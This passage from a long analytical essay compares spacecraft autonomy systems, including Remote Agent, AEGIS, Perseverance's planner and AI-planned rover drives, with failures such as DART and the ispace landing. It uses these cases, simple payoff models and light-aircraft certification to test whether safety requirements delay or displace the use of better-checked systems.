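AEGIS and the driving software each control one function. Chung identifies only three systems that coordinate the whole spacecraft: Remote Agent, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on Earth Observing-1, and the on-board planner on Perseverance. The last two went into regular service.

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment was the JPL software that ran alongside Livingstone 2 on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. When it detected an event such as a volcanic eruption in the satellite's images, a planner called CASPER could change the schedule to take another look, and a separate program carried out the new plan. The experiment began in 2003, became part of routine operations and continued until the satellite retired in 2017. Bernard and colleagues had suggested that Remote Agent's planner would suit a long-running observatory, where the software could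 prepare the next plan while carrying out the current one. Earth Observing-1 was close to that kind of mission, but it used a different planner.

The software ran on a secondary processor, which limited the harm it could do. Once, according to Hayden and colleagues, a file disappeared while CASPER was using it. The autonomy software stopped, and engineers had to restart the processor. The satellite survived and the software returned to service, so it did not have to be free of faults to be used regularly. Amini and colleagues say the experiment improved the science return and saved a significant amount of mission time.

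Perseverance's planner took longer to enter service. Chung listed it as "not yet deployed" in March 2023, some months before NASA began using it. People choose the rover's activities, and the planner adjusts their timing based on how long earlier ones took and how much energy is left. If it fails, the team can return to a fixed schedule. The planner was in use as of 2026, and Aerospace America reported a productivity gain of more than 10%.

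Tests on Earth had suggested that much larger gains were possible. In one study cited by Amini and colleagues, a rover that worked from broad scientific aims instead of a list of activities needed 80% fewer Martian days to complete a campaign. That rover had far more freedom than Perseverance's planner and was in no danger of being lost on Mars. The two results are not directly comparable, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much science may be lost to cautious limits.

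JPL has also tested dynamic targeting in Earth orbit. In July 2025 a small commercial satellite, CogniSAT-6, tilted forward to photograph the ground ahead. Its software checked the image for clouds and then decided where to point the camera as the satellite passed over. The whole process took about 90 seconds. The test showed that a satellite could avoid wasting pictures on clouds without waiting for instructions. A mistake would have led to little more than a cloudy picture.

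Autonomy functions that succeed on one mission still may not be used on the next. Amini and colleagues complained in 2020 that large and competed missions did not regularly use even functions that had flown successfully and offered high value for their risk.

### Comparing the cases

The table sorts these systems by four features that might explain whether missions used them again. The entries are judgements. "Continuing team" means that an organisation kept developing or supporting the software.

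| System and use | Mission impossible without it? | Limits on the harm it could do | Fallback | Continuing team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent, Deep Space 1 | No | Short trial that controllers could stop | Ordinary flight software | Yes, for its parts |
| Livingstone 2, Earth Observing-1 | No | Only reported faults | Ordinary fault protection | Yes, with little money |
| AutoNav, Deep Space 1 cruise | No | Controlled only the course | Ground navigation | Yes |
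| AutoNav, Deep Impact | Yes | Used only near the comet | None good enough to hit the comet | Yes |
| Terrain-relative navigation, Perseverance | Yes, at the chosen site | Only chose the landing spot | Very little | Yes |
| AEGIS, three rover missions | No | Only aimed instruments | Blind targeting, or a choice by scientists | Yes |
| Self-driving, three rover missions | No | Could stop and wait | Drives planned by people | Yes |
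| Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment | No | Ran on a secondary processor | Ordinary commands | Yes |
| On-board planner, Perseverance | No | Adjusted activities chosen by people | Fixed schedule | Yes |
| Dynamic targeting, CogniSAT-6 | No | Only pointed the camera | Ordinary imaging | Yes |

Missions used autonomy when they could not do without it, even if a mistake could end the mission. Deep Impact and Perseverance took that risk because no ground team could do the work in time. Missions also used autonomy that was helpful but not essential. AEGIS, the driving software and both planners that went into regular service made missions more productive, and all of them had a fallback and limits on the harm they could do.

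Remote Agent and Livingstone 2 had those protections too, so safeguards alone did not lead to adoption. They lacked a benefit that a mission could see every week. AEGIS, by contrast, produces extra measurements, and the planner on Perseverance lets the rover do more work each day. Livingstone 2 would have been useful only when something broke, and nothing within its scope did. Remote Agent spent its short trial doing things that Deep Space 1 could already do.

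Having a continuing team does not explain why some software was reused and other software was not, either. Ames kept working on Livingstone for years after 1999, moved it from one vehicle to another and began developing a successor. A team may be necessary for reuse, because somebody has to adapt the software, but Livingstone had one and still did not enter regular service. JPL ran the rover missions that used its software, so its developers had less trouble finding a first user.

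### Was the cost of checking to blame?

Slow processors ruled out some uses of autonomy, especially rapid planning, but not on-board planning altogether. Remote Agent's planner, which used about a quarter of the spacecraft's processor, was too slow for fast events, and an overloaded processor caused one of Livingstone 2's false alarms. But AutoNav worked within similar limits on Deep Space 1, and the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment went into routine operation on the same overloaded processor that Livingstone 2 used.

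Lost funding and cancelled missions explain most of what happened to the uses expected in 2000, but not why AutoNav was used on new missions and Remote Agent was not. One reason is that a comet mission needed AutoNav badly enough to pay for it, whereas Remote Agent depended on test programmes that NASA could cancel without giving up any science mission.

There is also good evidence that checking took a lot of work. That work kept Livingstone 2's model small, and the NASA panel lists testing for each mission among the barriers to on-board navigation. Schwabacher and colleagues add that engineers had to write some of Livingstone's supporting code from scratch for every new vehicle, and that adjusting its settings took experience and "perhaps art". This work would be greatest for software that coordinates a whole spacecraft, which fits the slower spread of broad autonomy.

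But Deep Impact's navigation and Perseverance's landing system also needed a great deal of checking, and they flew. The cost of assurance seems to have mattered most when the benefit was small or uncertain. A mission that could use a ground team had little reason to pay for testing a planner, even at a reasonable price. In that situation, "too expensive to check" and "not useful enough" describe the same decision, and cheaper tests would change it only if the software was worth something to the mission.

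Ten cases cannot show how much each cause contributed. Several of the systems came from the same laboratory and flew on the same rovers, so they are not independent. The features also tend to occur together. For example, a program that only aims a camera is easier to check, does less harm when it fails and has an obvious fallback. Missions that considered autonomy early on but dropped it may have left no public record.

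Even a few cases can disprove sweeping claims. NASA did reuse flight-tested autonomy, adopted some that it could have done without, and twice put on-board planning into regular service. To show that assurance costs alone kept broad autonomy off spacecraft, we would need a mission that had a strong use for such autonomy, enough money and a fast enough computer, but rejected it because of the checking it required. None of these ten cases is such a mission.

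## What missions used instead, and how well it was checked

Most missions that flew without an on-board planner kept the command sequences that Remote Agent's designers had hoped to replace. Whether this was displacement or delay depends on how well those sequences were checked, and on whether any mission gave the decisions a planner would have made to less thoroughly validated software.

### Command sequences and three lost spacecraft

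Castano and colleagues explain that teams at JPL plan on two timescales. Strategic planning starts before launch and sets the aims of each campaign. Tactical planning turns those aims into activities for the next flyby or the next few days, and the team removes observations until the plan fits within the spacecraft's resources. The plan is then checked against the usual flight rules and simulated.

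These checks suit a list of activities. They may be less effective for an upload that changes software or data already stored on the spacecraft, because an error there can go unnoticed until the spacecraft uses the altered memory. Uploads of this kind preceded the loss of three spacecraft.

The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 towards Mars in July 1988. According to The Space Review's *Planetary orbit insertion failures (part 2)*, controllers sent it a software upload on 29 August with a single wrong character. The error switched off the system that controlled the spacecraft's orientation, which engineers would normally do only in tests on the ground, and the flight software had no safeguard against it. The solar panels no longer faced the Sun, and the batteries ran down. Controllers discovered the error only when the spacecraft missed a scheduled contact on 2 September. The article is a later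 history, not an official inquiry, and does not explain how the upload got past review.

The loss of the Viking 1 lander is better documented. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes how commands reached the lander. During the main mission, computers at JPL passed commands to the antenna stations and verified them automatically. After JPL retired those computers, a small remaining staff designed each command sequence, and an engineer sent it to a station by teletype. Station staff loaded it by hand, the engineer read it back, and a separate team checked the pattern of bits. These checks confirmed that the station was sending what the project had written, but could not reveal a mistake in the sequence's design.

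On 19 November 1982, the team sent new instructions for charging the lander's batteries. Three of the four batteries had lost much of their capacity, and specialists had recommended the change to make them last longer. The team received no reply. Engineers soon realised that the new instructions had overwritten the data for pointing the lander's antenna at Earth. The lander's one working receiver depended on that antenna, so the error threatened communication in both directions.

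In January 1982, the team had sent the lander a program to make it transmit by itself after about two months without contact. That program also relied on the antenna pointing the right way. Recovery attempts continued until March 1983. Engineers calculated that their strongest signals should have reached the lander even with its antenna badly pointed, so something else may have failed too.

The third spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, had worked in space for ten years when it fell silent in November 2006. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the loss to a tiny inconsistency more than a year earlier:

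1. In September 2005, operators updated a stored antenna angle on two redundant control systems, but entered it with slightly different precision on each. The difference was harmless in itself.
2. In June 2006, they tried to make the two copies match and sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. This removed the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the direction in which the antenna would point in an emergency.
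3. On 2 November, a command to move the panels drove one of them against its physical stop. Fault protection treated the panel as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation, which exposed a battery to direct sunlight.
4. The battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut off the current. The other battery could not carry the load alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours.

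Controllers could not see what was happening because the antenna was pointing away from Earth. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, which were inadequate to catch the errors. NASA had also cut the mission's staff and budget as it extended the mission, but the board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss. NASA JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* adds that the board wanted more thorough reviews of all non-routine changes to stored data.

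We can't calculate a failure rate from these three losses without knowing how many comparable uploads all missions sent, including harmless ones. Mudgway counts 269,500 commands sent by NASA's antennas to the two Viking orbiters alone. The losses do show that human review could miss a fatal error, and that fault protection did not always contain it and, on Mars Global Surveyor, made matters worse.

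None of these missions had turned down Remote Agent. Two ended before it existed, and NASA launched Mars Global Surveyor in 1996, while the team was still developing it. An on-board planner probably wouldn't have removed this risk either, since its domain model is also stored data. Deep Space 1 flew with a different asteroid file from the one on the testbed, and nobody noticed until the planner behaved oddly.

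### Planning software that stayed on the ground

Part of Remote Agent's technology did reach a major science mission, but it ran on computers in California rather than on the rovers. After Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, their operators planned each day's work with MAPGEN, a program from Ames and JPL. It combined JPL's existing tool for editing plans with EUROPA, an Ames planner that descended from the one in Remote Agent. Some engineers worked on both.

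Scientists submitted the activities they wanted, with priorities, and MAPGEN tried to fit them into the day without breaking the flight rules. If an operator moved one activity, the program shifted others to keep the plan valid, changing as little as possible. The operator could reject the program's choices. This arrangement suited the work because the scientists' preferences were hard to write down in advance, and people often recognised a poor plan only when they saw it. Once the operator was satisfied, other team members turned the plan into commands and checked those too.

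Moving the planner to the ground made its failures much less serious. If Remote Agent's planner ran out of time in flight, the spacecraft would wait on standby. If MAPGEN could not fit every activity into the plan, an operator could drop one and try again before sending anything to the rover. The engineers did not have to show in advance that the planner would work in every situation, because people would examine each plan before using it.

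JPL has since applied the same arrangement to a very different kind of planner. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA JPL, 2026) describes two drives for which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, chose the route. Normally, people study the terrain and mark the rover's waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Claude instead identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and slope data, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December.

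Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says the AI planned the route "without the input of human route planners", but that describes the first draft at most. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving, reviewed its plans and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split the route into shorter segments there.

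The rover's team already used the simulation every day, so engineers could test Claude's routes with it without first having to understand how Claude had chosen them. That matters because nobody can inspect a large AI model the way engineers could read the explicit rules in Remote Agent's planner. The rover's self-driving software also provided some protection, since it looks for hazards between waypoints.

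The two drives covered 456 metres, about 1% of the 45 kilometres Perseverance had driven by 11 October 2026 according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). They show that the method can work, but not how often Claude would propose a bad route or whether a person would have found a better one. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that Claude would halve route-planning time. The actual saving will depend on how carefully people keep reviewing its routes.

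Checking plans individually works only if there is time, and if people and simulators can detect a bad plan. A Mars rover can sit still while its drivers look over a route, but a spacecraft passing Triton cannot wait eight hours for someone on Earth to approve a new observing plan.

### Autonomy that flew with too little checking

Some missions clearly did not check their on-board software well enough. In April 2005, NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name). The $110 million spacecraft was supposed to find a small satellite in Earth orbit and manoeuvre around it for about a day without human control. Instead, it bumped into the satellite at about 1.5 metres per second and ran out of fuel minutes later, less than 11 hours into the mission.

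In a summary published in 2006, NASA's mishap investigators traced the failure to navigation. When DART's estimate of its own position differed too much from its GPS measurements, the software replaced the estimate with a new one based on the GPS data. But the receiver's velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each new estimate drifted away from the measurements until the software reset it again. The spacecraft kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that were partly imaginary. Its collision-avoidance system relied on the same faulty navigation.

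The receiver's error was already known, and a software fix existed, but the DART team had not installed it. Tests could not expose the problem because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly. The investigators also criticised a late change to a navigation setting that the team had not tested properly. DART had begun as a high-risk, low-budget project, and its designers had rejected some expert advice because they thought acting on it would be too risky. Remote Agent's team had also refused late fixes to avoid disturbing tested code, but that policy is much less safe when the tests are unrealistic, as DART's were.

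The Japanese company ispace had a similar problem with its first attempt to land on the Moon, in April 2023. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres, and its measured altitude jumped. The software classified the jump as a sensor fault and began to ignore the readings. When the lander was still about 5 kilometres up, the software calculated that it had reached the ground. The lander continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

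In its own analysis, published the following month, ispace explained that it had changed the landing site after the critical design review and that its simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the new approach. It discovered this gap from the failed landing. Remote Agent's team had found a similar gap a few months before its flight, after shortening its scenario.

An older Soviet case comes closer to what safety-tax arguments predict. In May 1971, the Soviet Union launched a spacecraft that was meant to reach Mars before two others and determine the planet's position accurately. A programming error stranded it in Earth orbit, but the other two left within three weeks anyway. The Space Review reports that they had to rely on an advanced but untested autonomous navigation system that engineers had intended as a backup to commands from the ground.

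One of them, Mars 3, steered itself to the planet and released its lander correctly, but then shut off its engine about 26 seconds early while entering orbit, so each orbit took almost 13 days instead of 25 hours. If the engine had stopped seven seconds sooner, the spacecraft would have missed orbit altogether. The apparent cause was inadequately tested software that could miscalculate how much the spacecraft had slowed during a strong burn. Engineers later improved the system, and in 1974 it guided Mars 6 to the planet after a transmitter failure made tracking from Earth impossible.

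### Why frequent flights change the calculation

Some commercial operators test autonomy by flying it many times. Amini and colleagues cite SpaceX's returning Falcon boosters as an example of private industry moving ahead with autonomy. The booster, the lower part of the rocket, steers itself back to a landing pad or a ship after launch. SpaceX's early landing attempts failed. In January 2015, a booster reached the ship but crashed after its steering fins ran out of hydraulic fluid, and the company put more fluid on later boosters. SpaceX first landed a booster successfully that December and has since made more than 500 landings.

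SpaceX could tolerate those failures because the booster had already finished its main job, and the company would otherwise have thrown it away. A landing attempt put little at risk beyond the landing equipment, some extra fuel and the ship. The crash in January 2015 did not stop the cargo from reaching the International Space Station. By contrast, losing a planetary spacecraft on the way to its destination means losing all its science.

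Repeated flights also provide far better evidence of reliability. If a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every flight, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails half the time would still succeed on two flights in a row a quarter of the time, so two successes are weak evidence. A system that fails 1% of the time would succeed on 300 flights in a row only about 5% of the time, so after 300 straight successes we could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 1%.

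This calculation assumes that the flights are alike and the software stays the same. Booster landings come close to meeting these conditions because each is much the same task near Earth. Planetary missions rarely meet them, since each new spacecraft would need its own domain model. SpaceX also needed many failures before it succeeded, and no manager of a single spacecraft could accept that.

Flying often is therefore another way to gain assurance, and sometimes a cheaper one. It can test a system thoroughly when failures are survivable and engineers learn from each one, but relying on it for a Mars orbiter would amount to flying the orbiter untested.

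### Displacement or delay?

An autonomous spacecraft that fails through poor testing is a case of displacement only if someone chose it over a better-checked system because of the cost of checking.

| What people used | What they used or would have used otherwise | Main evidence before use | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command sequences | The same method | Flight rules, simulation and human review | Delay |
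| MAPGEN | Planning with simpler ground tools | Human approval of each plan | Delay on board, reuse on the ground |
| Claude's rover routes | Routes drawn by people | Simulation and review of each route | Not displacement so far |
| DART, 2005 | Rendezvous with people in control | Tests with an unrealistic GPS model | Poor checking, but no clear displacement |
| ispace's lander | No practical way to land from Earth | Simulations that left out key terrain | Poor checking, but no clear displacement |
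| Mars 3's navigation | Navigation with help from an earlier spacecraft | Inadequate software tests | Displacement, but not because of cost |
| SpaceX's booster landings | Throwing the booster away | Repeated flights | Neither |

Command sequences count as delay even though they sometimes failed, because they were the existing method and most missions had far more experience with them than with any on-board planner. But the old method did not always receive more scrutiny than the new one. A board examined individual lines of code before Remote Agent's team could change them. Seven years later, an edit to Mars Global Surveyor's memory went through procedures that could not catch a wrong address. Familiar methods can become less safe when nobody checks them closely, particularly late in a mission when the staff is small.

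Claude's routes are harder to classify. Claude's reasoning is much less open to inspection than Remote Agent's, which suggests displacement, but JPL's alternative was a human planner, and each route had to pass the same kind of simulation before the rover received it. If operators later reviewed the routes less because they were usually good, the arrangement would move towards displacement without any change to the AI.

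Mars 3 is the only case in the table where engineers clearly fell back on a less tested system to do a job they had planned to do another way. They did so because the spacecraft they needed had failed and the Mars launch window was about to close. The Space Review does not indicate that the cost of testing drove the decision. The case suggests that a deadline can lead to displacement even when engineers have a safer method in mind. It happened almost three decades before Remote Agent flew, so it is not evidence of how missions responded to that software.

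The cases therefore favour delay, at least for the kind of decisions Remote Agent made. This judgement covers only missions with public records. A project that replaced a planner with a complicated, poorly tested script might never have described it that way, and if the script worked, nobody would have investigated it.

### What waiting cost

Delay avoided some risks, but it also cost money. Amini and colleagues calculated that a 20% gain in efficiency would have freed $480 million of the $2.4 billion NASA spent on operations over ten years. They took the spending figure from a dataset on planetary exploration, so it probably leaves out much of NASA's other science.

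The 20% is only an illustration. Some of the money pays people to study data or repair faults, and an on-board planner would not replace all of them. Amini and colleagues recommend an independent study of how far autonomy could reduce operating costs, which suggests the answer was not yet clear.

Lost science is sometimes easier to estimate. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that Perseverance's idle time has fallen significantly since its on-board planner took over on 5 October 2023, about 31 months after landing. The planner raised productivity by more than 10%, so if the rover had used it from landing, it could have done roughly three extra months' worth of work. But the software was not ready at landing, so caution accounts for only part of that loss.

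On Dawn, a short interruption in thrust caused a much longer delay. The spacecraft's ion engines pushed so gently that they had to run for most of the journey, and it could not quickly make up for lost thrust. Four days without thrust delayed its arrival in orbit around Ceres by 26 days, or about six and a half days for each day lost. According to a projection that Amini and colleagues cite, another three days without thrust would have added about 24 more days, or eight for each day lost. Each day that a spacecraft like this waits for help may therefore delay it more than the day before.

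This matters more as missions change. Six of the planetary mission concepts that Amini and colleagues reviewed in 2020 planned to use electric propulsion, which includes ion engines. Other concepts would make it difficult for the spacecraft to wait for people. A proposed Mercury lander would have to work through the night with no contact for six weeks. Intrepid, a proposed Moon rover, would have to cover 1,800 kilometres in four years, with people stepping in no more than once every 6 to 16 kilometres. Perseverance took more than five years to drive 45 kilometres. If Intrepid's drivers spaced waypoints as Perseverance's usually do, they would have to place at least 18,000.

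## The safety-tax argument as a choice between three options

Missions that did without an on-board planner mostly kept the method they already had. That outcome is easy to overlook in arguments about the safety tax, which usually compare a safe system with an unsafe one. The claim that safety requirements can backfire depends on several steps:

1. Making a system safe, and producing evidence that it is safe, costs money, time or performance.
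2. The developer pays this cost but bears only part of the loss if the system fails.
3. If requirements raise the cost far enough, the developer gives up the well-checked system.
4. The developer uses a less checked system instead. (This step needs evidence.)
5. The less checked system does more harm than the well-checked one would have done.
6. Heavier requirements can therefore make the world less safe.

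Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three, because a developer that gives up the checked system may instead use no system at all. LessWrong's entry on the tax includes this option in its extreme case, where making an AI system safe would remove all its usefulness, so people would have to either use an unsafe system or get no benefit from AI. Step 4 also assumes that the less checked system is available, which an enforced requirement covering every system would prevent.

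### Three taxes and two remedies

Jan Leike, who was working on AI alignment at OpenAI, divided the safety tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability, which Leike suggests measuring by the extra computing a safer model needs to match its unsafe counterpart. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%.

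A development tax is the money and effort spent making the model safe, including researchers' time and payments to people who rate its answers. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the OpenAI model it was based on. A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a raw model and having one safe enough to release. The wait was about nine months for GPT-3, but reusing code and data later cut it to about three.

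A safety tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, so the company had a commercial reason to do the extra training.

Which tax matters most depends on the kind of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already separated performance, cost and date. If the first project to reach a certain level of AI gains a decisive lead, a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price could still lose by arriving 100 days late. In a slow contest between many products, price would matter far more than a 100-day delay.

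All three taxes appear in the spaceflight record. Testing Remote Agent was a development tax, but inventing it was not, because an unchecked version would also have had to be invented. Any part of the wait for Perseverance's planner that was spent on checking was a time-to-deployment tax, and the limits on what the planner may decide are a performance tax.

Paul Christiano's two remedies are to pay the tax or to reduce it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry, paying it can mean persuading individual developers to pay or helping a group coordinate so that they can all pay. Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment* (2020) describes reducing it either by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by transforming existing ones so that they become aligned without losing much usefulness.

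Spaceflight has equivalents of both. The financial incentive that Amini and colleagues proposed for missions carrying autonomy would help pay the tax, while a small, well-tested monitor reduces it. Governments could also pay part of the tax for AI developers. In an article summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel argue that tax policy could encourage the development of safer AI.

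### Working through the choice

Suppose a developer can use a thoroughly checked system, use a less checked version of it, or wait and keep its existing method. The expected payoffs are:

- Checked system: *V* − *pL* − *A*
- Less checked system: *V* − *qL*
- Waiting: *S*

*V* is the value of having the new system, and *S* is the value of continuing without it. The checked system fails with probability *p*, and the less-checked one with a higher probability *q*. *L* is the loss the developer itself bears if the system fails. *A* is the cost of assurance, which for simplicity can include all three of Leike's taxes.

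As an illustration, let *V* be 100, *S* be 60, *p* be 1% and *q* be 6%, and suppose a failure would cost the developer 1,000 and assurance costs 20. The checked system is then worth 100 − 10 − 20 = 70, the less checked one is worth 100 − 60 = 40, and waiting is worth 60, so the developer pays for the checking.

| Developer's loss (*L*) | Cost of assurance (*A*) | Checked | Less checked | Waiting | Best choice |
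|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 70 | 40 | 60 | Checked |
| 1,000 | 35 | 55 | 40 | 60 | Waiting |
| 200 | 20 | 78 | 88 | 60 | Less checked |
| 200 | 9 | 89 | 88 | 60 | Checked |
| 200, with a ban on less checked systems | 20 | 78 | Unavailable | 60 | Checked |

If the developer stands to lose 1,000, raising the cost of assurance from 20 to 35 makes it delay. If it stands to lose only 200, it prefers the less checked system even when assurance costs 20. It will choose the checked one only if assurance costs less than 10 or a rule removes the less checked option.

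The cost of assurance, *A*, affects whether the developer gives up the checked system, but not what it does next. That depends only on whether *V* − *qL* is greater than *S*. With these numbers, the developer will use the less checked system if it would lose less than about 667 in a failure, and wait if it would lose more. Showing that assurance is expensive therefore isn't enough to settle step 4. We also need to know how much the developer would lose in a failure and how well it can manage without the new system.

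Competition can lower the value of waiting, since a developer that waits may lose customers to a rival. If *S* fell from 60 to 30, a developer with 1,000 at stake would prefer the less checked system to waiting. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of research with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes a model of this kind of rivalry, in which competitors divide their spending between safety, which affects the chance of disaster, and performance, which affects how they compare with their rivals.

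The three-way choice assumes that the developer knows how likely each system is to fail. If the loss from a failure was 1,000 and the developer wrongly believed that the less checked system failed 2% of the time, it would value that system at 80 instead of its true value of 40, and would choose it over the checked one at 70. Overconfidence can therefore lead to the same choice as a high safety tax, even when the developer could easily afford the checking.

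### When delay is healthy

Delay is healthy when the harm it avoids is greater than the benefit it gives up, counting losses to other people as well as to the developer.

Suppose the developer would lose 200 in a failure and other people would lose 800. Waiting instead of using the less checked system gives up a benefit of 40, the difference between *V* and *S*. The developer's own expected loss from using the system is only 12, so it goes ahead. The expected loss to everyone is 60, so waiting would be better by 20. Checking the system properly would be better still if it cost 20, since the total payoff would be 70.

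Benefits to other people count too, such as the savings that later missions would make if one mission flew a planner first.

Even when the developer is right to wait, the rule that made it wait may be a bad one. In the table, a developer with 1,000 at stake waits when assurance costs 35. Suppose that 15 of the 35 pays for paperwork that makes failure no less likely. Without the paperwork, the developer would choose the checked system and gain 70, instead of the 60 it gains by waiting. The paperwork requirement therefore causes a loss of 10 without making anyone safer than the checked system would have. To judge a delay, we need to know how much the required assurance would have reduced the chance of failure.

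### Where the spaceflight cases fit

For a spacecraft on a quiet cruise, an on-board planner offered little that a ground team couldn't do, so *V* was only slightly higher than *S*. Suppose *V* were 65 instead of 100, with the loss still at 1,000. The checked system would be worth 55 even if assurance were free, so the mission's managers would wait. Many managers who might have considered Remote Agent after 1999 were probably close to this position.

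Deep Impact was in the opposite position. Nobody could have steered its impactor into the comet from Earth, so waiting was worth almost nothing. With *S* at zero and a loss of 1,000, a mission would accept an assurance cost of up to 50, compared with 30 when waiting was worth 60. If assurance cost more than 50, it would fly the less checked system rather than give up. A mission that cannot wait will accept a higher cost for checking, but is also more open to displacement if checking is too expensive or too slow. Mars 3, with its poorly tested backup navigation, shows how this can happen.

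Thorough checking may not be worthwhile where a failure would do little damage. This was true of AEGIS's choice of rocks and SpaceX's early booster landings. Using a less thoroughly checked system is sensible in such cases, as long as other people don't bear a large part of the loss.

The existing method has its own risks, as the loss of Mars Global Surveyor showed, and *S* should include them. A manager who treats the existing method as risk-free will wait too often.

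### Light aircraft and the cost of approval

Light aircraft offer some of the best evidence from a certified industry that safety requirements can keep safety equipment out of use. One example is the angle-of-attack indicator, which shows a pilot the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Avionics Today's *FAA Alters Angle of Attack for Crash Prevention* (2014) reported that loss of control, mainly through stalls, accounted for nearly 40% of fatal accidents in US general aviation, which is mostly private and recreational flying. It named the cost of regulation as the main barrier to installing these indicators.

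In February 2014, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made angle of attack indicators easier to approve. Under the procedure in *Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems* (Hempe and Seipel, 2014), officials could rely on a manufacturer's signed statement that its indicator met an industry standard, without first auditing the factory. In most cases, the manufacturer could assess the effects of a failure by reasoned judgement instead of a detailed analysis.

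The FAA kept rules that limited the harm a bad indicator could do. An indicator had to work independently of certified equipment, though it could share electrical power with it. It could not replace the aircraft's stall warning, and it had to be labeled as not for use as a primary instrument. Pilots could not use it to justify a slower approach or a shorter landing. These limits made lighter checking more reasonable, much as the ability to shut off Remote Agent made its trial acceptable.

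Manufacturers responded quickly. Four new indicators appeared at an air show that July, according to the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee's *Angle of Attack Indicator Update* (2017). More followed, and some manufacturers began offering them on new aircraft. The FAA extended the approach to other optional safety equipment with *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016), which offered a simpler route for equipment whose failure would have only minor effects. In 2017 the FAA also replaced many detailed design rules for small airplanes with broader performance standards. *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction* (2022), an FAA fact sheet, acknowledges that the high cost of certification had been a significant barrier.

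This is good evidence that lowering the cost of approval brought safety products to market, but weaker evidence that it prevented accidents. In 2017 the committee was still trying to find out how many aircraft had the indicators. One study found that pilots who had them lowered the nose about 0.7 degrees more during the final turn before landing, which the researchers took as a sign of a more stable approach. Another found more stable approaches among pilots with more training and access to the indicators. But the indicators made no difference in simulated engine failures, and at one university, pilots who had them without training flew less stable approaches than the other groups.

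The indicators are also a case of delay rather than displacement, because owners who found them too expensive mostly kept flying with the instruments they had. If the indicators do prevent stalls, the delay was unhealthy, because the old requirements held back a benefit in order to guard against a fairly small risk.

### Choosing a less checked aircraft

Displacement more plausibly describes how some owners choose a whole aircraft. In the United States, people can fly an amateur-built aircraft under an experimental certificate, with no federal design requirements for its materials, structure or instruments. Since 2004 they have also been able to buy a light-sport aircraft, which must meet industry standards but doesn't need the full certification required of a conventional airplane.

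In *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023), the FAA proposed letting light-sport aircraft be larger and more capable. It hoped that owners deciding between a light-sport aircraft and one held to lower standards would then choose the light-sport aircraft. AIN's *FAA Announces Final MOSAIC Rule Oshkosh Event* (2025) quotes the FAA giving the same reason for the final rule. Here a regulator is using the displacement argument that people will choose a less checked product if the limits on a better-checked one are too tight.

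Amateur-built aircraft seem to be much less safe than factory-built ones. *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10% of the US general aviation fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2*, by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reports that they had three times the accident rate of factory-built aircraft on similar kinds of flight from 1988 to 2010. More than half of the amateur-built aircraft's accidents began with mechanical problems, mainly engine failures, so the way people flew does not fully explain the difference.

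The FAA did not show how many owners had chosen amateur-built aircraft because of the light-sport limits. Some people build their own aircraft because they enjoy it, and would do so under almost any rules. Those who wanted a heavier or faster machine were avoiding the limits on performance more than the cost of testing. The new certification rules took effect on 24 July 2026, so it is too early to tell from accident records whether they have made flying safer.

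### Why wider adoption may not make flying safer

Glass cockpits, which replace round dials with computer screens, show that a safety technology can spread quickly without reducing deaths. By 2006, more than 90% of new piston-engined light airplanes in the United States had them. The NTSB expected them to make flying safer, and compared 5,516 airplanes with glass cockpits to 2,848 with conventional instruments, all made between 2002 and 2006. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) reports that the two groups had a total of 266 accidents from 2002 to 2008, 62 of them fatal.

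Airplanes with glass cockpits had proportionately fewer accidents, but a larger share of those accidents were fatal. They had 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.43 for airplanes with conventional cockpits, according to the blog post *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*. These rates came from only two years of flying and a small number of accidents.

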